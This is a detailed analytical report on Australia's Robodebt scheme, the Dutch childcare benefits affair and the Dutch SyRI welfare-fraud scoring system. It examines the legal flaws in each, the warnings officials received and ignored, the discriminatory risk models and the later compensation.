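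The Ombudsman had asked about the law, and officials misled him. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice and supplied a new opinion by one of its lawyers, who argued, without citing any statute or case, that Centrelink could use income averages "as a last resort". The same lawyer had worked on the earlier advice, and the Royal Commission found that a colleague had put pressure on her. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for more, officials handed over the 2014 advice and falsely told them that Human Services had since changed its plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. For the next two years, ministers cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

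The department's standard defence became that averaging was a last resort and an established practice. Centrelink had averaged income before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement that the average reflected their actual pay. Under Robodebt, averaging was the normal outcome. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system, had debts based on averages.

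### Why an average could not prove a debt

Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, presented a paper on the scheme at a conference of administrative lawyers on 20 July 2017. He compared the scheme to *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case in which the High Court ruled against officials who had applied their own policy on school leavers instead of the statutory test for unemployment benefit. Hanks argued that a person's failure to disprove a debt does not create one. A Human Services lawyer in the audience emailed a running summary to the department's chief counsel, who passed a version to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, that evening. Neither sought outside advice.

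Carney set out the argument most fully in his April 2018 article. It starts from the fact that a welfare debt exists only if a statute creates it. Centrelink has to establish that it paid a person more than they were entitled to, and no provision creates a debt merely because two databases disagree.

The next premise is that average income does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight unless their income never varied. This matters because entitlement to unemployment or student benefit depends on actual income in each fortnight, adjusted by credits that people build up while earning little. Carney compared averaging with trying to work out a given fortnight's rainfall from the annual total. The premise is very hard to dispute because it is arithmetic applied to a clear statute. The department could have answered that a particular person's pay was steady, but it would have had to check.

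Carney then asked who has to prove the debt. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Federal Court held that neither side bears a formal burden of proof in welfare cases. The official has to be satisfied of the relevant facts, and if the evidence leaves the matter uncertain, the outcome depends on what the statute requires the official to be satisfied about. To raise a debt, the official must be satisfied that there was an overpayment, so an official who remains uncertain cannot raise one.

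The department might have found some support in the same case. One judge accepted that an official may draw an unfavourable conclusion when only one side knows a fact and does not reveal it. Someone who ignored a letter about unexplained income could seem to fit that description. But Centrelink had the power to demand pay records from employers, and many people never saw the letter. Even if a person was hiding something, their silence would not show which fortnights they had worked.

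The last premise is about how strong the evidence must be. *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a divorce case from 1938, established that a serious allegation needs stronger proof than a trivial one. Carney argued that an accusation of debt is serious because it affects a person's reputation and people entering some professions may have to disclose it. This is the most debatable of the premises, since many of the alleged debts were for a few hundred dollars. Carney did not need it, because if an average is no evidence of fortnightly income, it fails even a lenient standard.

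Later, the department's chief counsel defended the scheme by arguing that officials may rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission replied that the best available evidence may still not support the decision.

Carney accepted that some people owed money, though usually less than Centrelink demanded, and he thought the tribunal should normally send cases back for a proper calculation rather than cancel the debts outright. His article wrongly describes the scheme as machine learning, when its central calculation was simple division. The mistake did not affect his legal argument, which depended on what the software used as evidence, not on how it worked.

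### From a draft opinion to the Amato orders

A tribunal member relied on Carney's article in a ruling against averaging. Human Services referred the ruling to Social Services, where officials asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that Centrelink could not determine entitlement by averaging income data from the tax office.

Social Services paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and averaging continued for another fifteen months. An assistant director who had doubted the scheme since early 2017 compiled all the legal advice in a folder and raised the matter with her superiors again that December, without result. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the Commission's view that the draft should have led Human Services to consult much earlier with the Solicitor-General, the government's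 most senior legal adviser on such questions.

Court cases eventually forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later, Human Services recalculated the debt and chose to reduce it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

Meanwhile the Ombudsman had drafted a second report, with a section on whether the scheme was lawful. On 8 March the new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. On 27 March the government's solicitors advised her department that treating the average as Masterton's real income had no statutory basis, but nobody corrected what Leon had told the Ombudsman.

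Human Services took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion, which it received on 24 September 2019. He advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt, or its amount, without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. His reasoning was the same as Carney's on the fortnightly rate and the burden of proof, but did not include Carney's point about *Briginshaw*.

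Deanna Amato had brought a second case in June. The government settled it, and in November the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Both sides had agreed to the declaration, so no judge had to choose between competing arguments. The minister had already announced, on 19 November, that Centrelink would no longer raise debts solely from averages. Carney had ruled in much the same terms 32 months earlier, and Social Services' lawyers had raised the problem almost five years earlier.

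### Whether a computer can make a decision

While Robodebt was running, many Australian scholars of automation were interested in a different question, which was whether a computer's output counts as a "decision" at all. The usual route to judicial review applies to decisions, so if no human decided anything, a court might have nothing to review.

The leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Full Federal Court decided in 2018. A tax official had used a template to produce a letter that appeared to offer to settle a taxpayer's debt, including interest, if he paid a lump sum of more than A$800,000 by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then claimed the interest, saying the letter was a mistake. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because a decision requires somebody to think the matter through and reach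 a conclusion, and the official had not done so. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep pace with automation, or people would be unable to hold the government to what its computers sent out.

*Pintarich* is a problem for anyone who relies on an automated letter, but it has almost nothing to do with what went wrong in Robodebt. The Amato declaration concerned the evidence for the debt. As Butt noted, welfare legislation already treated a computer's decision as that of a human official, and the tribunal heard appeals against Robodebt debts throughout.

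Involving staff in the process did not make the debts lawful. Before the online system was ready, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on averaging. In early 2017 Tudge added a manual step before the averaging, and the resulting debts were just as unlawful. Automation increased the number of debts and made it harder to reach an official who would look at the file.

Applying broader legal principles would not have revealed the defect either. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) uses Robodebt to illustrate how automation affects transparency, procedural fairness and the ability to have a decision reviewed. The scheme did badly on all three, but even a letter that fully explained the averaging would have demanded money that nobody had shown was owed.

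A second 2018 piece by Carney, *Robo-Debt Illegality*, describes a Senate committee's 2017 inquiry. The witnesses knew general legal principles but not welfare law, so they did not direct the committee to the specific flaw. The committee recommended that the department take back responsibility for proving debts, but Carney argues that the department had never lost it.

### The cost, and what nobody had predicted

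In May 2020, the government promised refunds after the Solicitor-General advised that it would lose a class action over the scheme. It repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion in total. Carney had estimated the unlawful demands at up to A$2 billion, which was close, though he could draw on the government's published savings target. The government settled the class action that November for a further A$112 million.

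The worst harm went beyond money. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands, knew of another death that appeared to have followed a letter, and was confident that there were more. The agency could not provide a number, and a reliable count may be impossible.

The lawyers foresaw some of the suffering. Butt feared that vulnerable people would pay debts they did not owe, and described a client too anxious to open a dispute. Carney expected the least powerful people to assume that Centrelink must be right and pay as quickly as they could. Both were writing after the complaints had started, so their predictions of harm deserve less credit than the legal argument. The 2014 advice was about a calculation, and officials sent the letters without consulting welfare organisations about the effect on people.

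Carney noticed by 2018 that the government was avoiding any forum in which it would have to defend averaging. He did not know about the 2014 advice, and his possible explanations included enthusiasm for new technology and a department in too much of a hurry to deliver savings. The Commission found that officials had known of the legal problem from the start and had kept it from Cabinet and then from the Ombudsman, which no published legal warning had predicted.

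The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them aimed at preventing concealment. It recommended, for example, that any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet with the proposal. A new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and Parliament has revived the Administrative Review Council. Kyrou argued that with these powers the tribunal would have confronted the scheme by March 2017.

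The Commission's evidence also led the class action's lawyers to reopen the case. They argued that the 2020 settlement had not accounted for what senior officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

The Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its report, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026. In it, a deputy commissioner found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

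The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions that witnesses had made to the investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal court. The investigators weighed the allegations under the *Briginshaw* standard of proof, which Carney had wanted Centrelink to meet before telling anyone they owed money.

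## The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the 2010s the Dutch tax administration ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often several years' worth at once, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Australia's government eventually conceded that Robodebt's debts had no legal basis, but the highest Dutch administrative court approved the rule behind the repayments until October 2019. A lawyer who predicted these cases from that court's judgments would usually have got the result right but would not have foreseen the scandal.

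The harm came from a very strict reading of the benefits law, from investigations that put whole groups of parents under suspicion, and from a risk classification model that counted non-Dutch nationality against an applicant.

### How a €200 gap could cost €10,800

The Dutch Parliament later asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, to examine the affair. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) explains how the scheme worked. Under a 2005 law, the state reimburses part of what parents pay to a registered childcare centre or childminder. The tax administration pays the money in advance, based on the parents' own estimate and with hardly any checks, and settles the account later. Parents must pay the rest themselves and be able to prove with bank statements that they did.

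For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 a year and an allowance covering 90 percent would receive €10,800 in advance and have to contribute €1,200. (The actual share ranged from a third for high earners to 96 percent for the poorest.) If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,000, a proportionate calculation would set the allowance at 90 percent of the €11,800 the childminder demonstrably received, or €10,620, and the family would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents who could not show their full contribution had no right to any allowance for the year, so the family would owe the full €10,800. Demands could reach back five years, so the same gap every year would cost €54,000 instead of €900.

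The tax administration relied on Article 26 of the 2005 law, under which a parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". That article applies once there is a sum to recover, but it does not specify how to calculate the sum, which was the subject of the legal argument.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials automatically assumed intent or gross negligence if a parent labelled as a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000. Parents marked in this way could not pay in instalments, so a family that owed €10,800 because of a missing €200 could have to repay it all at once. The administration marked some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, and a later review found the mark unjustified in 94 percent of cases. This shows that officials rarely had the evidence for it, but not that 94 percent of these parents were innocent, because the figure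 includes cases in which officials had simply failed to record a reason.

### Suspicion by the group

In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal ring had recruited people to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and go home. The press called it the Bulgarian fraud. It did not involve childcare benefits, but politicians demanded a tougher line on all benefits. That September the tax administration set up a team to look for "facilitators", middlemen such as tax advisers and childminding agencies that might be organising fraud. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits department examined the parents who used it. The team assumed that 80 percent of these parents were "bad" and 20 percent "good".

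The best-known case, code-named CAF 11 Hawaï, concerned one childminding agency. Reports from municipal health inspectors had supposedly pointed to fraud. The benefits department stopped the parents' payments before their deadline for sending in evidence, and no fraud emerged. In 2019 a team leader reviewed the file against the administration's own audit manual and judged that the investigation was unsound and did not sufficiently justify what had happened to the parents.

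The case began with tips from outside, and officials then worked through each parent's file by hand, according to *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned from the accounting firm PwC. Statistical software did not choose the families, but staff did run database queries on the parents, which from 2013 included their first and second nationality. Menno Snel, the state secretary then responsible, told Parliament in June 2019 that nationality had never been a reason for opening such a case, because these cases always started from a tip.

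Even if that was true of how cases were opened, officials also used nationality to decide how far to extend an inquiry. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at least forty times as many people.

### What the reviewer could not see

The administration adopted the risk classification model in 2013 to find applications that were likely to be wrong. Its developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". An application earned points for each factor it met. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster.

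An example with invented points shows how this worked together with the all-or-nothing rule. Two parents, one Dutch and one not, file otherwise identical applications, each with €200 missing from the proof of payment. Each application scores 46 points before citizenship is counted. Lacking Dutch citizenship adds 6 points, and officials review applications that score above 50. The Dutch parent's application stays at 46, and the software approves it. The other parent's application scores 52, so an official reviews it and finds the missing €200, and under the all-or-nothing rule that family owes €10,800.

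The official in this example has applied the rule correctly, and the gap in the evidence is real. Nothing in the file would look discriminatory to a supervisor or a judge. Officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether it had reached them because of a missing invoice or partly because the parent was not Dutch, and could not take this into account. Parents knew even less, because the tax administration kept the model's workings secret and often refused to tell them what was missing from their evidence.

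The difference in risk scores is visible only when someone compares applicants. According to a University of Antwerp summary of the affair, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested the software with two fictitious profiles that differed only in citizenship, and the non-Dutch profile got the higher risk score.

Sources disagree about the role of human review. The Antwerp summary says that parents flagged by the model lost their allowance without any assessment by an official, whereas Amnesty describes a manual review. Both may be partly right, because Amnesty also writes that payments stopped as soon as the model selected somebody, so the review would have come after the parents lost the money.

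### The warnings in order

| Date | Who gave the warning | What it concerned | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Council of State, Advisory Division | The new law needed a hardship clause | Income-related benefits, including childcare |
| 2009 | State Advocate (the government's lawyer) | Officials should assess each family's actual costs | Childcare benefits |
| By 2019 | Some lower courts | Ruled for parents, against the strict reading | Childcare benefits |
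| 2016–17 | Four public advisory bodies | Benefits could quickly push people into serious debt | Benefits in general |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, inside the tax administration | Stopping the CAF 11 payments was unlawful | Childcare benefits |
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Disproportionate treatment of 232 families | Childcare benefits |
| 2018 | Marlies van Eck, doctoral thesis | Errors that spread through linked government systems | Automation in general |
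| 2018 | Council of State, Advisory Division | Citizens' position when government decides digitally | Automation in general |

The warnings about childcare benefits concerned law and procedure. The two warnings about automation came five years after the model began scoring parents. None of the eight warnings appears to have identified the model's use of nationality as a factor, which the Data Protection Authority did not establish until July 2020.

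The earliest warning, and one of the best, came from the Advisory Division, which comments on bills. Before Parliament passed the 2005 law, the Division objected that the bill had no hardship clause to let officials depart from a rule when the result would be too harsh. The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts, pointed out that such a clause could lead to a large number of appeals. Parliament adopted a clause that covered only the test of a family's assets, so it did not help a parent with a missing bank statement. A broader clause followed in 2020.

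In 2009 the tax administration asked the State Advocate what to do about parents who had paid no contribution through dubious childminding agencies. The State Advocate advised setting a lower allowance and then assessing each case individually, but thought that provisionally reducing the allowance to zero was "arguable", provided that parents could still show what childcare had cost them. Officials who wanted to reduce allowances to zero could have found some support in the word "arguable". The administration made that reduction but dropped the individual assessment.

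### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen became the benefits department's first coordinator for professional and legal standards in September 2016. A manager asked her to look at the handling of CAF 11, partly because the National Ombudsman had begun to investigate it.

On 8 March 2017 the tax administration lost an appeal in one of the CAF 11 cases. The Council of State confirmed that a parent was entitled to €7,112 for January to August 2014. The court kept the rule that parents must have paid the whole year's costs, but made an exception because the administration had stopped the payments carelessly and in breach of the rules on suspension. The months before and after the stop therefore had to be judged separately.

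Palmen finished her memo two days later. She wrote that the administration had used the wrong legal basis to stop benefits for about 300 people, disregarded their legal protection and the burden of proof, and left objections unanswered for two years. She found no sign that officials had ever had working instructions for such cases. She called the conduct reprehensible and advised management to uphold the parents' complaint and compensate them through a settlement.

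The memo came almost three years after the payments had stopped, so it was mostly a diagnosis, but it contained two forecasts. Palmen expected severe criticism from the Ombudsman, which arrived that August. She also warned that the matter would escalate to the state secretary if management ignored the Ombudsman's recommendations, and it escalated in 2019. She was wrong to think that the administration had a strong case against the agency itself, but her legal conclusions did not depend on that belief.

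Within a day, Palmen's warning reached people who could act on it. One member of the management team replied that this would become an exceptionally big issue. The same manager wanted the sentence in which Palmen said she would have advised against the appeal reworded, and a colleague changed it. The team discussed the memo on 14 March at an away day without a formal agenda. The memo had no date, addressee or signature. Nobody sent it to the team's secretary, so it never entered the filing system.

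Management responded, but not as Palmen had advised. A working group met the lawyer who represented some of the parents. The group insisted that parents hand over evidence before they received any money, although such demands had caused many of the problems. It also objected, reasonably, that a settlement would take away the parents' right to appeal. The lawyer suspended the talks in June. Palmen had left the department in May, partly because of a disagreement over where her function belonged in the organisation. The director did not raise the memo with the head of the tax administration because he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman.

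In 2018 auditors searched the administration's shared drive for documents on CAF 11, but they checked only file and folder names and did not find the memo. Palmen sent it in again on 4 June 2019, after Snel asked whether anybody had raised doubts earlier. A briefing sheet for Snel mentioned the memo, but three days later a sheet on another subject replaced it. PwC found no clear explanation for the change. People it interviewed thought officials had dropped the reference because the warning had never reached the top of the organisation. Parliament received a redacted copy of the memo in October 2020 and the full text that December.

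Unlike the 2014 advice on Robodebt, Palmen's memo dealt with one investigation, not the whole method. If management had followed her advice exactly, a few hundred families would have received their money sooner, but the all-or-nothing rule would have stayed in place.

### The Ombudsman and the general warnings of 2018

The National Ombudsman published *No Power Play but Fair Play* on 9 August 2017 and recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents. The ministry did not offer it and left the parents to apply for damages. Unlike Australia's Ombudsman on Robodebt, the Dutch Ombudsman was right, but neither office could force a department to change. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule and Australia's income averaging both lasted until late 2019.

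Van Eck, a lawyer who had studied administrative law and information technology, wrote her thesis on what she called automated chain decisions, in which an agency takes a fact from another agency's database, makes a decision and passes the result to the next agency. In an interview with Radboud Recharge, published by Radboud University, she explains that a change in the Dutch population register reaches all connected agencies within 24 hours. It affects a family's benefits, which affect its taxes. Mistakes spread just as fast and are much harder to undo. When she tried to find out who was responsible for a decision, officials kept referring her to somebody else, and they assumed there was a reason for whatever the computer flagged.

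Van Eck's account of the officials fits the affair well, because staff trusted a score that nobody had explained to them. Her main mechanism, in which a wrong entry in one register spreads to another, fits less well. The typical parent lost the allowance over a real but small gap in the paperwork, which the rule turned into a large debt. Van Eck later blamed a combination of administrators under pressure to fight fraud and a belief that technology could easily do it, and added that the courts had failed to take account of the human side.

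The Advisory Division's 2018 advice covered digital government as a whole. It called on agencies to explain the data and decision rules behind an automated decision, and to give people meaningful contact with an official. Both measures would have helped parents who could not find out what they had done wrong. But an agency could have explained the all-or-nothing rule fully and still charged the family €10,800. When the Advisory Division gave this advice, judges in another part of the same institution were still upholding the rule.

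### The court that upheld the rule

Those judges sit in the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the final court of appeal for benefits cases. From 2012 until October 2019, their rulings relied on several steps of reasoning.

A parent who had not paid the full contribution did not meet the conditions for the allowance, and Article 26 then required repayment of the entire sum. Article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act generally prohibits orders with disproportionate consequences, but the duty to weigh interests gives way where a statute restricts it. The Division held that Article 3:4 could not apply to reclaimed childcare allowances, whatever portion was in dispute. Some parents won before lower courts, but the tax administration appealed and the Division overruled those decisions.

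Parents could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions and requires a fair balance before the state takes them. The Division answered that an advance was not a possession, because parents could not reasonably believe they were entitled to it until the administration had checked their claim. The Venice Commission objected that the checks often took years, during which families had to live on the money.

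The Venice Commission concluded that the wording of Article 26 had never compelled the strict reading, and it noted that the same Division had weighed proportionality in other disputes over income-related allowances. The strict reading had some justification, because the state was handing out large advances almost unchecked and the contribution was compulsory. Dutch judges also may not strike down an Act of Parliament for breaching the constitution, but a softer reading did not require them to do so.

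On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed itself in two judgments, although the text of Article 26 had not changed. It now held that the tax administration could set an allowance according to the part of the costs that a parent had paid. The administration therefore had a choice about how much to reclaim, and Article 3:4 required it to weigh the consequences.

The Division explained that the large number of similar cases over the years had shown how serious the financial consequences were. This is only partly convincing. A judge did not need hundreds of files to see that a debt of thousands of euros was out of proportion to a few hundred euros unaccounted for, and lower courts had already been ruling in favor of parents. In fairness, the tax administration seems to have withheld its general instructions from the files it gave to the courts. The Division acknowledged in a November 2021 review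 of its own case law that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

The State Advocate's 2009 advice on what the law required was close to what the Division held ten years later, but it would have been a wrong prediction of how the court would rule on a parent's appeal in, for example, 2014. Desk-based legal analysis normally treats the highest court's settled case law as the best evidence of what the law is, which in this affair would have led a careful lawyer to tell parents that they had no case.

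### What the investigators found about nationality

The Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality to select people for investigation was discriminatory and broke European data protection law. That December a parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the administration, the legislature and the judiciary had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The committee especially criticised judges for reasoning away the principles of good administration that should have protected parents. The government resigned within a month. The cabinet admitted that the tax administration had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

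Amnesty went further in October 2021 and called the model racial profiling. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not mean that it had used nationality as a risk factor, presumably because the software did not distinguish among foreign nationalities. Amnesty was right to reject this, because a factor that separates Dutch citizens from everybody else distinguishes by nationality. Whether it also discriminates by race is harder to say, because many Dutch citizens belong to ethnic minorities and many foreign residents do not. Amnesty's argument that it does relies partly on other evidence, such as the investigation of Ghanaians and officials' references to Caribbean families as an "Antillean nest".

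A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services more widely, published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in February 2024. The committee again held Parliament, government and courts jointly responsible and warned that a similar scandal could still happen.

### How much the algorithm mattered

Amnesty's report on the scoring model calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the affair, which people often describe as an algorithm scandal. The Antwerp summary says that machine learning and automation played "a certain part", but its account gives them a large one. It describes some victims who lost their allowances because software was very good at spotting trivial mistakes, such as an omitted signature, and others who lost them because the scoring model had picked them out.

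The all-or-nothing rule explains the size of the parents' debts better than the scoring model does. Without the model, the CAF 11 families would still have lost their benefits, since officials started from a tip and worked by hand. Parents whom the administration checked for any other reason would still have owed a full year's allowance for a small gap. Without the rule, the model would still have discriminated, and foreign parents would have had to answer more questions and wait longer for their money, but most of those whose papers had a minor fault would have repaid a small sum. The model affected which parents faced the rule, and there seems to be no reliable count of those harmed that way.

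Automation still mattered. Former staff told PwC that the department depended on automated processing because of the number of payments and constant changes. Most of its employees held fairly junior posts and had little room to depart from a strict decision tree. Van Eck also says that officials could stop the benefits of thousands of people with a few clicks. The Antwerp researchers conclude that automating a flawed process magnifies its flaws, which describes the Dutch case better than the idea that a computer malfunctioned.

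The administration also had a financial reason not to examine its fraud findings too closely, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. Michigan's unemployment agency had likewise stood to gain from findings of fraud.

### Compensation and a new set of ignored warnings

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It had expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people eventually received compensation.

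*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated as victims had not been victims. At €30,000 or more each, their compensation comes to at least €600 million. The government had recognised these parents as victims because the tax administration had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter. Officials had warned from the start that records showed many of these letters had been sent. Successive state secretaries knew about the records but did not let the staff who assessed claims use them. Earlier in 2026 the government's audit service concluded that there was no doubt about the records' accuracy.

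NRC relied on seven sources close to the operation and on internal emails and memos, so the figure is an informed estimate rather than a count. The ministry did not explicitly deny it, but said that nobody could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. It had chosen to believe parents, it said, because officials widely assumed the letter records were incomplete. That was understandable after years in which officials had distrusted parents, but it meant that the government again decided about a large group without checking the individual files. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the recipients may keep the money, and that the unjustified claims delayed help for the real victims.

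Some sums are much larger than the minimum. In July a court found that a family that had received almost €700,000 had not been a victim, "with today's knowledge", according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

Sandra Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress. By September 2026 her ministry had finished nearly all the basic assessments, but many parents were still waiting for payment for their additional losses. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) describes two routes. Parents can enter their losses on a government website and may get an offer after a month, or they can tell their story to an independent foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose the foundation. It completes about 300 cases a month, but would need to complete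 at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the cabinet sent Parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities. Money cannot settle all the claims, because some parents lost custody of their children while they were in financial trouble. The government had promised to reassess every such case, but according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), that will not happen for the time being.

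## Dutch welfare risk scoring after the SyRI judgment

In February 2020, a civil court in The Hague struck down the rules behind SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which linked government databases to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The groups that sued argued that SyRI invaded privacy and discriminated against people in poor districts, and they won on privacy. Nobody measured whether SyRI discriminated, because the government kept the model secret and SyRI ended with the judgment. The nearest evidence comes from Rotterdam and Amsterdam, which let journalists examine their own welfare fraud models.

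### How SyRI chose people

The Hague District Court (2020) sets out the procedure in its judgment. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. It then went like this:

1. The bodies sent their files to a data bureau, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Software compared the coded files with a risk model, a set of indicators that officials had fixed in advance. Each indicator earned points, and a score that reached the cut-off was a potential hit.
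3. The bureau decoded the potential hits and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved investigation.
4. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each person selected, and a register kept a record of it for two years. Nobody had to tell the person.

One indicator was that two benefit recipients had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. Another was that someone had several lock-up garages and had registered several vehicles in a short time. The government's lawyers explained that less probable indicators earned more points. If so, an unusual but innocent circumstance could score highly, though outsiders could not check whether this happened.

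Officials had linked files in this way for years. In a 2005 project covering 65 municipalities, they compared welfare recipients' water consumption with the living situations the recipients had declared. SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014, and five projects followed, all in what officials called problem districts.

### Objections to the draft rules

The Advisory Division of the Council of State reviewed the draft decree in May 2014 (Staatscourant, *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak*, 2014). To limit what SyRI could use, the draft listed 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, education, pensions, debts and health insurance. The Division could hardly think of any personal data that fell outside the list. It also warned that poorly specified risk models could lead to a "fishing expedition". People investigated without result would probably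 never find out, so the Division suggested telling them afterwards.

The data protection authority advised the minister not to submit the decree as drafted, according to the explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014).

Minister Lodewijk Asscher listed his changes in a letter to Parliament, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2014). He narrowed the definition of health insurance data to whether a person was insured, set a two-year limit on the register, and required officials to destroy, within a month, data that led to no risk report. He renamed "detention data" as grounds for exclusion from benefits, although agencies could still use the fact that somebody was in prison. There were still 17 categories of data. He refused to notify individuals, because it would take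 too much effort and would show calculating citizens how to avoid detection.

Before the first project under the new rules, both warnings had therefore reached the person who could act on them. He accepted many of the drafting points but kept the two features that mattered most in court six years later, the breadth of the data and the secrecy. The court repeated the Division's remark that it was hard to imagine personal data SyRI could not use.

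Neither the Division's 2014 advice nor the minister's account of the authority's objections mentions discrimination. The Division raised it in 2018, in its general advice on digital government, which used SyRI as an example. It also associated SyRI with self-learning software there, a link the government denied. If the denial was true, the Division made a mistake similar to Carney's earlier one about Robodebt.

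### What the court decided without seeing the model

A Dutch lawyers' human rights committee, several privacy and patients' groups and two individuals sued in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union confederation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The last condition requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion.

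The court accepted the government's aim of fighting fraud. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. But they argued that the intrusion could not be necessary because SyRI's projects had produced no results. The court replied that the government did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. It did not object in principle to linking files or using risk profiles.

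The government lost because the court found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between its benefits and its intrusion on privacy. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying that people would adjust their behaviour. The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, while the government said it compared existing files using a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell which description was correct. They assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but found that the legislation allowed it.

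Without seeing the model, people could not defend themselves against a risk report, and people the software had cleared could not check that officials had used their data properly. The human review in the second phase did not solve this, because how the analysts made their selection was also secret. Each agency judged whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined data beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The judges concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

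The claimants' theory was that discrimination would arise if officials checked some districts more than others. If 5 percent of households in each of two districts have some irregularity, and officials check 1,000 households in the first and 100 in the second, they will find about 50 cases in the first and 5 in the second. The first district then looks ten times worse, which seems to justify checking it again. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported the claimants with a brief. The American Society of International Law quotes it as warning of threats "in particular for the poorest in society".

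The judges agreed that SyRI might make connections based on bias, such as bias about income or immigration background, and that nobody could verify whether the safeguards prevented this, but they did not find that it had happened. They said that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily unlawful. They did not decide whether SyRI broke the EU's data protection regulation, including its ban on fully automated decisions. They also refused to order the government to hand over the models, since the claimants could ask an administrative court for them.

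This reasoning let the claimants win without proving any harm. Because the government had chosen secrecy, it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. In practice, this put something close to a burden of proof on the government. The forecast that SyRI was unlawful proved right. Nobody examined what SyRI did, so the forecast that it would fail cannot be confirmed or counted as a false alarm.

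The judgment left in place a separate provision that let agencies share data, and Rotterdam kept using its own scoring model for more than a year afterward. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a cruder tool, consisting of a spreadsheet and a short program, that more than a hundred other municipalities used over two decades to score benefit recipients for fraud risk.

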